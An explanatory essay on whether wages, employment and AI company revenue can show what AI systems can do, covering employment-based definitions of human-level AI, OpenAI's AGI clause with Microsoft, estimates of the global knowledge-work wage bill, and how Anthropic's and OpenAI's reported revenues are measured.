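# Economic indicators as evidence about AI capability and human-level performance

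## Economic tests of human-level AI and the reasoning behind them

People cite economic indicators, such as wages, company revenue, customer spending, employment and share prices, as evidence of what AI systems can do. If customers pay an AI company billions, its models presumably do something worth that much. But if that sum is small compared with what people earn for similar work, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued, perhaps the models cannot yet do that work. Both inferences depend on several steps, any of which can be wrong.

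The usual alternative to an economic test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers choose the tasks in advance, and their choices have misled them before. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives chess as an example. In 1958, Allen Newell and colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would get at the core of human intellect. In 1976, I. J. Good still took grandmaster-level chess as a sign that machines far beyond human intelligence were close. Chess programs overtook the best players in the late 1990s, but in 2013 general AI still looked decades away.

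The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* discusses a related risk in testing AI with exams written for people. These exams were designed to distinguish between people or to judge whether a person was fit for a task. A person who passes a bookkeeping exam can almost certainly also read a badly scanned receipt and remember what the client said last week, so examiners don't check for these abilities. An AI system that passes the same exam may not have them.

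In *Beyond the Turing Test*, the blogger amistrongeryet asks whether AI can "hold down a job". Someone who pays for a month of bookkeeping is asking much the same thing. They need the whole job done, including the parts that no test designer thought of, and they can stop paying when it goes wrong. This is a reason to treat spending as evidence of AI capability. But spending doesn't reflect capability alone, because buyers also respond to price, law, habit and fashion.

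### Basic terms

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone sets it up and uses it well, whether or not anyone pays for it. The condition about good use matters. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* reports that a typical ChatGPT power user consumes seven times as much computing power as a typical user, and links the difference to more advanced uses across a wider range of tasks. OpenAI has an interest in this claim because it sells the product, but it is plausible that most customers leave much of the capability unused.

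Human-level performance means doing a stated body of work at least as well as the people who now do it for pay. Both the work and the people must be specified, because a system can match the median proofreader but not the best one. Knowledge work is paid work that mainly produces information or decisions, such as programming, law, accounting and analysis. Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through firms and households. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of a word, that AI companies use to measure and bill for the use of their models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. It does not include prices or sales, so it can serve as a check on measures that do.

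### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. AI programs would pass the employment test if they could perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The extract in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* includes job titles he sampled from a public jobs database, among them paralegal, proofreader, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. A system that did all knowledge work at human level would therefore still fail on much of the list. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard. He asked in reply what else "human-level" could mean, since humans do all of those jobs.

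As MIRI points out, he then asked only whether the capability to automate the jobs exists, not whether employers actually automate them. He did this partly because many jobs disappear for other reasons, as the making of buggy whips did. So neither full employment nor mass layoffs among paralegals would show whether machines had passed the test.

To check whether an AI passes, MIRI suggests a standard list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. This makes the test practical, but it again relies on exams designed for people. Another way is to ask experts. Bessen et al. (2020) describe how Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had a panel of machine learning experts judge whether some 70 occupations could be automated. In 2013 the experts classed accountants, loan officers and judicial law clerks as fully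 automatable, provided there was enough data. By 2020 employers had fully automated none of the three.

Employment figures would look the same whether the experts were wrong about the technology, as Bessen et al. suspect, or the technology was capable and employers did not use it. As an example of the second possibility, Hernández-Orallo writes for the OECD that it may one day be possible to automate most of a physician's tasks, but ethical objections or social pressure may still prevent it.

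The most precise modern version of Nilsson's idea is a milestone in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The milestone, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, is roughly a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system must be able to fully automate 95% of American remote-work jobs if dropped into the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Fixing the date prevents the set of jobs from changing as occupations become obsolete. Granting the system resources and preparation time separates its capability from how widely it has been adopted. Half of the country's AI-relevant computing power must also be enough to automate any 10% of those jobs.

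### "Most economically valuable work"

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is again based on ability, so a system could meet it in a laboratory without having any customers. It is stricter than Nilsson's in that the machine must do better than people, but less strict in that it covers only "most" of the work.

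The definition uses money only to specify which work counts, and does so loosely. Suppose a town has 60 cleaners earning $30,000 a year, 30 clerks earning $50,000 and 10 lawyers earning $170,000. A system that outperforms the clerks and the lawyers covers two of the three occupations, 40 of the 100 workers, and $3.2 million of the $5 million in wages. That is most of the work by pay but not by headcount. Weighting work by its current price also makes the measure change as machines lower prices. Once machines do the clerks' work for almost nothing, its price falls, and they would then get less credit for doing it.

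Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change forecasts of human-level AI. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey that asked AI academics two similar questions. Their median answer was 2047 for when machines could do every task better than people without help, but 2116 for when it would be possible to automate every occupation completely. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Some respondents may have been thinking about adoption when they read "occupations", although the question asked only about ability.

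The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the company's charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### The $100 billion clause

A contract needs a more definite definition of AGI than the charter's. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, and under the companies' agreement Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from that point. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported on an unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies. Under it, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors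 were entitled, about $100 billion.

Summaries can easily drop the words "ability to generate" from the clause. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the clause as an addition to the charter definition, under which the systems "need to generate" the money. It adds that OpenAI was then making a loss and expected no annual profit before 2029. On that reading, nobody could declare AGI until the profit appeared in the accounts, whereas the wording that Willison quotes would in principle have let OpenAI declare it based on a forecast, before earning any of the profit.

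The $100 billion figure came from the investors' profit caps. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in planning documents from early 2023, aimed for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion. Had OpenAI promised its backers half as much, the threshold for AGI would have been $50 billion. Profit also depends on much besides ability. A company with human-level systems and several equally good rivals might never make $100 billion, because its customers could threaten to leave.

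Later agreements first changed who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, then dropped the test. Under the October 2025 terms that Microsoft (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Willison also quotes a joint statement of February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI remained the same. Under the April 2026 terms from Microsoft (2026), the payments no longer depend on AGI. They run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032.

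The announcement does not mention AGI, but both Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take the quoted phrase to mean that the clause is gone. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* repeats the $38 billion figure from The Information, which Reuters could not verify. The contract now has two dates and a payment cap in place of its test for AGI. Microsoft cited predictability as a benefit of the change, which is an ordinary commercial motive, and it would be a stretch to infer from it a view on how near AGI is.

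### What a company would give up

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places the Automated Coder milestone at the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

This is weaker than it sounds. Write Y(H, A) for the software output of a company with engineers H and AI systems A. Leaving costs aside, the company reaches the milestone when

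Y(0, A) ≥ Y(H, 0),

that is, when the AI systems without the engineers produce at least as much as the engineers without the AI systems. Suppose the engineers alone would produce 100 units, the AI systems alone 110, and the two together 250. The company has passed the milestone. Yet firing the engineers would cut its output from 250 to 110, and it would do that only if 140 units were worth less to it than their salaries. An Automated Coder could exist in a company that was still hiring programmers.

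Because the choice also depends on costs, a company with very expensive engineers might prefer to keep the AI systems even if they produced only 90 units. The working definition in the AI Futures Project's model avoids this problem by comparing only productivity, with the AI systems allowed to use 5% of the company's computing power. It therefore tests the AI systems' ability, whereas the short version tests the company's willingness to pay. Both are hard to observe, since no company faces such a stark choice, and a monthly bill for coding tools is only a lower limit on what the company would pay to keep them.

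A system can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If a country banned the use of a system that could do everything a paralegal does, the system would still have the ability Nilsson asked for in that job. But it would not be doing any paralegal's job there or earning anything, and no law firm there would give up an employee to keep it. A companion chatbot with a billion subscribers might earn $100 billion in profit without doing any job on Nilsson's list.

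### From capability to revenue

Anyone who argues from money to ability is working backwards along a chain. A system has some capability. Part of that capability amounts to useful work, meaning work that meets a buyer's standard once someone has paid for the checking and correcting. Buyers adopt the system for some of the useful work. The seller charges a price, and finally the company records revenue. For work that people already do for pay, a rough formula is

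R = W × u × a × p,

where R is annual revenue, W is what employers pay people for the work in a year, u is the share of it that the system can usefully do, a is the share of that part which buyers hand over, and p is the price as a fraction of the wage.

Suppose W is $100 billion. If a system can do half the work, and buyers use it for a fifth of what it can do and pay 5% of the wage, it earns $0.5 billion. A system that can do only a twentieth of the work also earns $0.5 billion if buyers use it for half of what it can do and pay 20% of the wage. Someone who sees only the revenue cannot tell the two systems apart, though the first can do ten times as much of the work.

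The formula gives a lower bound on u but no upper bound. Adoption cannot exceed 100%, and buyers will rarely pay more than the wage, so u must be at least R/W, which is 0.5% here. High revenue can therefore rule out low capability, but capability could still be high when revenue is low.

High revenue sets a floor on AI capability only if it comes from the work in question, and most rival explanations of high revenue are ways that condition could fail. The money may come from entertainment, tasks that nobody used to pay for, trial budgets that firms will later cut, or start-ups spending their investors' cash. Even revenue that meets the condition may show ability in only one kind of work. The AI Futures Project reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) in early February 2026, nine months after its release.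 Programmers would be unlikely to pay that much for a tool that did no useful programming, but their spending is not evidence that AI can do the work of paralegals, let alone roofers' helpers. The same group extrapolates AI revenue towards the size of the world economy as one rough guide to timing, but acknowledges that it is unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI.

Low revenue can have several explanations. The system may be too weak, the conclusion sceptics want to draw. But firms may also be slow to reorganise, regulators may forbid the use, competition may have pushed the price down towards the cost of computing, or the developer may be keeping its best system for itself.

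Low revenue is stronger evidence against capability the longer buyers have had to adopt a system. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can do accounting as well as today's practicing accountants. If it has been on sale for one year, they might expect low revenue with 80% probability if it can do the work, because firms change slowly, and with 98% probability if it cannot. Seeing low revenue would then lower their estimate only from 50% to about 45%. After ten years on sale, the two probabilities might be 20% and 95%, and low revenue would lower the estimate from 50% to about 17%. They might give revenue equal to half of all accountants' pay within the first year a 2% chance if the system can do the work and a 0.1% chance if it cannot, so seeing it would raise the estimate from 50% to about 95%. People who argue about AI revenue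 often disagree about these probabilities without stating them.

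## Estimating what the world pays for knowledge work

Careful estimates of W, the wage bill in that formula, can differ by a factor of three, mostly because people disagree about who counts as a knowledge worker. This is true even though governments survey pay regularly, which should make W the easiest of the five quantities to find.

### Counting American knowledge workers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) estimates employment and mean pay in about 830 US occupations as of May 2025. Multiplying the two gives each occupation's wage bill. There were 1,687,890 software developers earning a mean of $148,100, so employers paid them about $250 billion a year. They held 1.1% of American jobs and received 2.3% of the pay. Adding programmers, testers, and web developers and designers brings the wage bill to about $301 billion.

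An estimate for knowledge work as a whole depends on which occupations are counted. A narrow count includes professionals in business and finance ($1.00 trillion), computing and mathematics ($0.63 trillion), architecture and engineering ($0.28 trillion), law ($0.18 trillion) and science ($0.14 trillion). Together they hold 21 million jobs and earn $2.2 trillion. Managers earn another $1.6 trillion. They belong in the count because most of them produce decisions, although the group includes people who run restaurants and building sites. With managers, the total is $3.9 trillion, or 36% of all American wages.

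Teachers ($0.61 trillion) and healthcare practitioners ($1.07 trillion) are harder to classify. The healthcare group, for example, includes both doctors who read scans, who mainly produce information, and surgeons, who don't. Counting both teachers and healthcare practitioners in full raises the total to $5.5 trillion. That still leaves out clerks and salespeople, some of whom also do knowledge work. Every ten million of them would add $0.47 trillion if they earned $46,590 each, the average for customer service representatives.

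Multiplying employment by pay gives total pay only if the pay figure is the mean. The median hourly wage across all occupations is $24.51 and the mean is $33.54, so using the median would understate the total by 27%. Even with the mean, the result is approximate. Most of the annual figures assume 2,080 hours of work, but the employment count includes part-timers, so someone who works 20 hours a week is counted at twice their real earnings. The survey also omits the self-employed and the partners in unincorporated firms, who include some of the best-paid lawyers and accountants, and this lowers the total.

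### Wages or full compensation

An employer who replaces a worker saves the cost of benefits as well as the wage. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), wages and salaries made up 70% of what private employers spent on workers in June 2026, and benefits the other 30%. Dividing wages by 0.7 therefore gives a rough figure for full compensation. This raises the estimate for software developers from $250 billion to $357 billion, and the estimate for professionals and managers from $3.9 trillion to $5.5 trillion. The ratio varies between occupations, but a single ratio is good enough here because the choice of occupations affects the total much more.

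### From one country to the world

A world estimate can start from total output and work down. Mint gives the World Bank's figure for world output in 2025 as $118 trillion. Labour's share of income comes from the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024), a brief from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour. Dawn's *Labour income falls amid rising inequality* reports the agency's estimate as 52.3% in 2022, with no change in 2023 or 2024. If the share stayed there in 2025, the world's workers earned about

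0.523 × $118 trillion = $61.7 trillion.

Each percentage point of labour's share is worth $1.2 trillion, so a small error does little harm, but a larger one is easy to make. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) quotes an ILO official who describes a "wedge of five percentage points" between growth in output per hour (58% from 2004 to 2024) and growth in labour income (53%). These figures imply that labour's share fell by about 3% of its former level (1.53 / 1.58 ≈ 0.97), not by five percentage points. This fits the fall of 1.6 points that Dawn reports.

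The $118 trillion figure uses market exchange rates. The main alternative, purchasing power parity, adjusts for differences in local prices. If an accountant abroad earns the equivalent of $15,000 at the market rate, in a country where prices are a third of American ones, the same salary counts as $45,000 at purchasing power parity. Purchasing power parity is a better guide to how much work people do, but market rates are better for a comparison with AI revenue, because an AI company can only exchange its foreign earnings at the market rate. However, a total based on market rates changes with the value of the dollar. If the dollar lost 10% against every other currency, the foreign part of the wage bill would grow by about $5 trillion, even if people did the same amount of work.

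The remaining step is to estimate how much of the $61.7 trillion goes to knowledge workers. The simplest assumption is that they take the same share everywhere as in the United States. This probably overestimates their share, because many poorer countries have more farmers and labourers. A lower estimate comes from assuming that knowledge workers outside the United States take half the American share. Half is a guess, but it shows how much the answer depends on the assumed share.

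| Who counts | US jobs | US wages | US full compensation | World, at the US share | World, at half the US share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals in business, computing, engineering, science and law | 21 million | $2.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $13 trillion | $8 trillion |
| Those professionals and managers | 32 million | $3.9 trillion | $5.5 trillion | $22 trillion | $14 trillion |
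| Those professionals, managers, teachers and healthcare practitioners | 51 million | $5.5 trillion | $7.9 trillion | $31 trillion | $20 trillion |

The same method puts the pay of the world's software developers at $0.9 trillion to $1.4 trillion. I think this estimate is much weaker than the American figure because it isn't based on a count of developers abroad.

### What a wage measures

In the textbook account, an employer keeps hiring as long as one more hour of work brings in more than it costs. The wage therefore settles near the value of the last hour hired. That value depends on how many people can do the work.

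Suppose the firms in a town would gain $200,000 a year from a first accountant, $150,000 from a second, $100,000 from a third and $50,000 from a fourth. If only three accountants live there, each can earn about $100,000, because that is what the third is worth to the firms. The firms pay $300,000 for work worth $450,000. When a fourth accountant arrives, each accountant's pay falls to about $50,000, so the total wage bill drops to $200,000 even though the value of the work rises to $500,000.

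So a wage bill can be well below the value of the work, and it can shrink while people get more done. Cheap machine labour would have much the same effect as the fourth accountant. W in the formula is what employers pay while the work is as scarce as it is today, and they would not pay that much for an unlimited supply.

The scarcity of a skill among people is also a poor guide to how hard the work is for a machine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that registered nurses earn an average of $150,280 in California and about $77,000 in Alabama, though nursing is presumably about as hard for a machine in either state. Computer programmers earn an average of $105,170 and preschool teachers $43,030, and many more people can learn to teach preschool than to program. Yet AI systems already write a great deal of code, and none can look after a room of four-year-olds. A system that could do the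 work behind half the wage bill might therefore be close to doing the rest or far from it.

### Anthropic's $40 trillion

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a much larger figure than those in the table. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed in October 2026, it said it believed that knowledge workers' work represented "more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025". Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* quotes the full sentence. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* treats the figure as Anthropic's "total addressable market", the annual revenue a company would have if it made every sale in its market, although the prospectus doesn't explicitly call it that.

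$40 trillion is too high an estimate of the world's wages for knowledge work, because it would be 65% of everything the world's workers earn. In the United States, professionals, managers, teachers and healthcare practitioners together receive only 51% of wages. Reaching 65% would require also counting 32 million clerks and salespeople at a customer service representative's pay. Knowledge workers' share is probably lower in countries where more people farm.

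But Anthropic wrote "economic value", which could mean output, including the profits and rents that go to the owners of capital, rather than just wages. Professionals and managers receive 36% of American wages. If they are credited with the same share of world output, their work comes to $42 trillion. I don't know whether Anthropic reasoned this way, but it would explain the figure without any strange assumptions. Economic value could also include what work is worth to employers beyond what they pay for it, like the extra $150,000 that the town's firms gained from three accountants, which nobody can observe directly. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* makes a similar complaint, that a market defined by the value of work is harder to verify independently. On either reading, the $40 trillion should not be used as W.

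The prospectus also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have an economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031. That is a cumulative total over several years, so it can't be compared directly with $40 trillion a year.

### Criticism of the market size

Criticism began before the filing, when the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Anthropic would tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion. Marcus (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion fantasy*, rejected the number outright. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish*, quoted the newsletter editor Fred Hickey, who called it an absurdity because the annual output of the United States is $32.5 trillion. Hickey's comparison is poor because it measures a global market against one country's output. Anthropic's figure is about a quarter of world output.

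A better comparison is with technology companies' sales. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, reports that the 191 technology companies in a broad American share index had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in the previous year. Anthropic's figure is more than twelve times as large because it counts human labour instead of software spending. Uber similarly claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by valuing all travel by private car and public transport, and critics called that marketing too.

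Alex Brunicki, an investor whom Nolan interviewed, defends the basic logic that if a product does a job from start to finish, the size of its market is what people are paid to do that job. But he expects professional investors to treat the number as a kind of mission statement and make their own forecasts, while small investors may accept it as stated.

Dina correctly gives the usual reply to the critics, which is that a ceiling is not a sales forecast. Anthropic did not claim that it would collect $40 trillion. But such a ceiling is compatible with almost any level of sales or capability. Some people still try to get a forecast from it. Asianet Newsable's *Forget SpaceX's TAM* quotes Nicholas Mugalli of World Trade Securities, who argues that even if 90% to 95% of such estimates is nonsense, capturing 5% would still be enormous. Five percent of $30 trillion is $1.5 trillion a year, but the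 $30 trillion estimate gives no reason to expect 5% rather than 0.5%. Brunicki also warns that models built on cheaper open-source systems could take much of the market.

Cabot Wealth bases a different objection on the customer case studies in the prospectus. Salesforce reported a 151% rise in output per developer, but PayPal saved only 45 minutes a week per sales employee, and the legal software company Legora reported saving 4.3 hours a week per lawyer. Those savings are about 2% and 11% of a 40-hour week. Companies usually choose flattering case studies, so the modest results outside software count against the idea that AI already does most knowledge work. They are weaker evidence about what the models could do, since they depend on how customers had used the models so far.

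### A range for later comparisons

A defensible estimate of full compensation for global knowledge work in 2025 is $10 trillion to $30 trillion, with $20 trillion as a middle value. An estimate well below $10 trillion requires excluding managers and also assuming that professionals abroad receive less than half the American share. An estimate well above $30 trillion has to include most teachers and nurses and many clerks and salespeople, or count something other than pay.

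The corresponding range for the United States is $3 trillion to $8 trillion. American software developers earn $250 billion in wages, or about $357 billion in full compensation. This estimate is much more reliable than either range because it doesn't require guessing which occupations to include. It is the better yardstick for claims about AI and programming, provided that the revenue compared with it also comes from programming in the United States.

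## Measuring what AI companies earn

The revenue to compare with a wage bill is what buyers paid for AI in a stated period, but published figures often measure something else. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year, while its prospectus reports $4.585 billion for 2025. Both figures can be right, because the first is an annual rate at year-end and the second is the total for the year, but using the first makes AI look about twice as big.

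### Run rate and recognised revenue

The $9 billion is a run rate, or annualised revenue, such as one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The $4.585 billion is recognised revenue, which a company books for a past period under accounting rules. The two would be equal if sales never changed, but when sales grow, the run rate is higher because the year's total includes earlier months, when sales were lower.

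Suppose sales grow steadily by a factor G over a year and end it at an annual rate of S. When a fraction t of the year has passed, they run at S × G^(t−1). Adding up the whole year gives revenue of S × (1 − 1/G) / ln(G), so

run rate / year's revenue = ln(G) / (1 − 1/G).

If sales double during the year, the ratio is 1.39. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $9 billion at the end. G is therefore 9 and the ratio is 2.47, so predicted revenue for the year is $3.6 billion.

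Anthropic booked about a quarter more than that because its sales grew fastest early in the year, leaving more of the year at the higher levels. Its booked revenue averaged an annual rate of $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, $5.5 billion in the third quarter and $8.2 billion in the fourth. Uneven growth also makes the formula unreliable for estimating G from the ratio. The actual ratio was 1.96, which would imply a G of about 4.7 if growth were steady, about half of Anthropic's real growth.

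No accounting rule defines a run rate, so each company chooses its own period and decides what to include. If a company multiplies one month's revenue by 12, a one-off $100 million job in that month adds $1.2 billion to its run rate. Multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four is less sensitive to one-off sales. For Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, this method gives $67.8 billion, close to the $65 billion run rate that You and Bye cite for the end of July.

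### Anthropic's accounts and OpenAI's leaks

The table gives revenue for each period and run rates at the dates shown, all in billions of dollars.

| Period | Anthropic, booked | Anthropic, run rate | OpenAI, reported | OpenAI, run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.163 | 1 (start of year) | | about 5.5 (start of year) |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.382 | | about 3.5 | 13 (August) |
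| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.040 | 9 (end of year) | | about 21 (end of year) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.731 | over 27 (end of March) | about 5.7 | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.555 | | about 6.7 | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.956 | 65 (end of July) | about 10 | almost 50 (September) |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | | | | about 50 (end of November) |

Anthropic's booked figures come from its filings with the American securities regulator. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives exact revenue for three of the quarters. Revenue for the other periods is calculated by subtraction, using the 2025 total and the nine-month totals in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). These are the best numbers available because investors can sue over false figures in a prospectus, although Rijo points out that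 the interim accounts are unaudited.

OpenAI does not publish its accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the quarterly revenue figure to an unnamed person who knew what OpenAI had told investors on a 10 November call. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also relies on one person. The second report adds little independent support because OpenAI gave investors the number.

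The figures for earlier quarters in OpenAI's column are estimated from growth rates. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times what it was a year earlier, which implies about $3.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025. It grew nearly 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which implies about $6.7 billion in the second. Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* reports growth of 18% in the second quarter, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first. The reported second-quarter loss of $10.1 billion, at a margin of −150%, also implies second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion.

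Comparing leaked figures for Anthropic with its later filing gives some idea of how far to trust such numbers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeated leaked third-quarter figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Days later, the company filed figures of $16.96 billion and 15%. The leak was within 1% on revenue but four percentage points too low on the margin, which depends on more accounting choices.

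Leaked run rates for OpenAI were much less accurate. After reports of about $70 billion, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the run rate at $50 billion. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* gives a similar account from a Reuters source. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) has the latest figure, again about $50 billion, and reports that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections.

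Even the corrected run rate is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's quarterly revenue. A run rate of $50 billion means about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves $5.8 billion for July and August together, an annual rate of about $35 billion. Yet OpenAI's run rate was already above $40 billion in August, according to You and Bye. Rounding may explain part of the gap, or the run rate may count some sales differently from the quarterly revenue. The quarterly figure is safer for comparisons.

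### Gross and net booking

Anthropic and OpenAI also count some sales differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. OpenAI uses net booking for certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, recording only the share it keeps.

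How an AI company accounts for a sale depends on whether it is the principal or an agent. A principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which role they have.

Axios cites a source familiar with Anthropic's finances who estimates that the company's reported revenue would be 6% to 10% lower if it left out the share kept by cloud platforms. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. These figures suggest that the platforms keep roughly 12% to 20% of what they sell for Anthropic.

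For OpenAI, the correction per dollar could be much larger. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, OpenAI counts about 20 cents as revenue when a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens through a cloud partner. At that rate, $1 billion of booked revenue represents $5 billion of customer spending. If $5 billion of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate came from these sales, booking them gross would raise the total to $70 billion. That total matches the earlier reports, but this explanation for them is only a guess.

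Gross revenue is the better figure to compare with wages because it counts everything employers pay for AI work, whichever company keeps the money. Anthropic's revenue therefore needs no correction for this comparison, while OpenAI's is too low by an unknown amount. An investor who wants to know what each company can spend would need net revenue, and so would lower Anthropic's figure instead.

### Counting the same dollar twice

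Adding up the revenue of several AI companies can count the same money more than once. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for a contract-review application. The application company pays Anthropic $60 for the model behind it, Anthropic pays Amazon $40 for computing power, and Amazon pays Nvidia $20 for chips. The four companies book $220 in revenue between them, though the law firm spent only $100.

One remedy is to count only what final buyers pay. Another is to subtract what each company pays its supplier from its revenue, which gives $40 + $20 + $20 + $20 = $100. The right figure also depends on the question. The $100 is the price of AI contract review, including the application company's own software and support, and the $60 is the price of the model alone.

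You and Bye cite an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that removes such duplication and puts the whole generative AI industry at a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was about $55 billion at the end of March and $105 billion by August, so between $70 billion and $120 billion belonged to other companies. You and Bye estimate that every other dedicated model developer earns less than $1 billion a year, so most of the remainder must have gone to large technology companies and sellers of applications.

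### Who the customers are

Some of Anthropic's business partners are also its investors. Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's stake at roughly $74 billion on paper. Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft are to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering.

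When a supplier invests in an AI company that spends the money on the supplier's products, the arrangement mostly inflates the supplier's revenue. If Google buys $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and Anthropic spends that money on Google's cloud, Google records $5 billion in sales and Anthropic records none. Anthropic's revenue would be misleading only if investors bought Claude to support the company rather than to use it.

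The customer figures limit how much this could matter. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue, or $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Even if all five were investors who had no use for Claude, $24.9 billion would remain. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that no single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue. Three cloud platforms carry nearly half the revenue, so at least one of them must carry more than 10%. Anthropic therefore evidently counts the firms that buy through a platform as its customers, rather than the platform itself.

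Dependence on a few customers makes revenue fragile. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that Anthropic did not name the five customers who provide a quarter of its revenue, and that many customers could cancel at any time because they have no long-term contracts. Relying on a few customers can also mean that revenue is evidence about a narrower range of capabilities. If the five mostly resell Claude inside programming tools, for instance, a quarter of the revenue depends on demand for one kind of work.

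Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers seems to be falling. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Thousands of separate purchasing decisions are better evidence of useful work than five large ones, although some buyers may still be experimenting.

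Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On nine months' revenue, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) raises the related problem of distillation, in which other developers train their own systems on a model's outputs. These developers are paying for training material, so their spending shows that the outputs are worth copying but doesn't replace anyone's wages.

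### Subscriptions, advertising and bundled AI

Consumer subscriptions are hard to compare with wages because a flat fee hardly depends on what the subscriber does. A translator might pay $20 a month and hand half her work to the AI, while her neighbour pays the same for recipes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts ChatGPT's paying customers at about 100 million, or 8.5% of weekly users. If they paid an average of $15 a month, an assumed figure, they would account for $4.5 billion of OpenAI's $10 billion in quarterly revenue.

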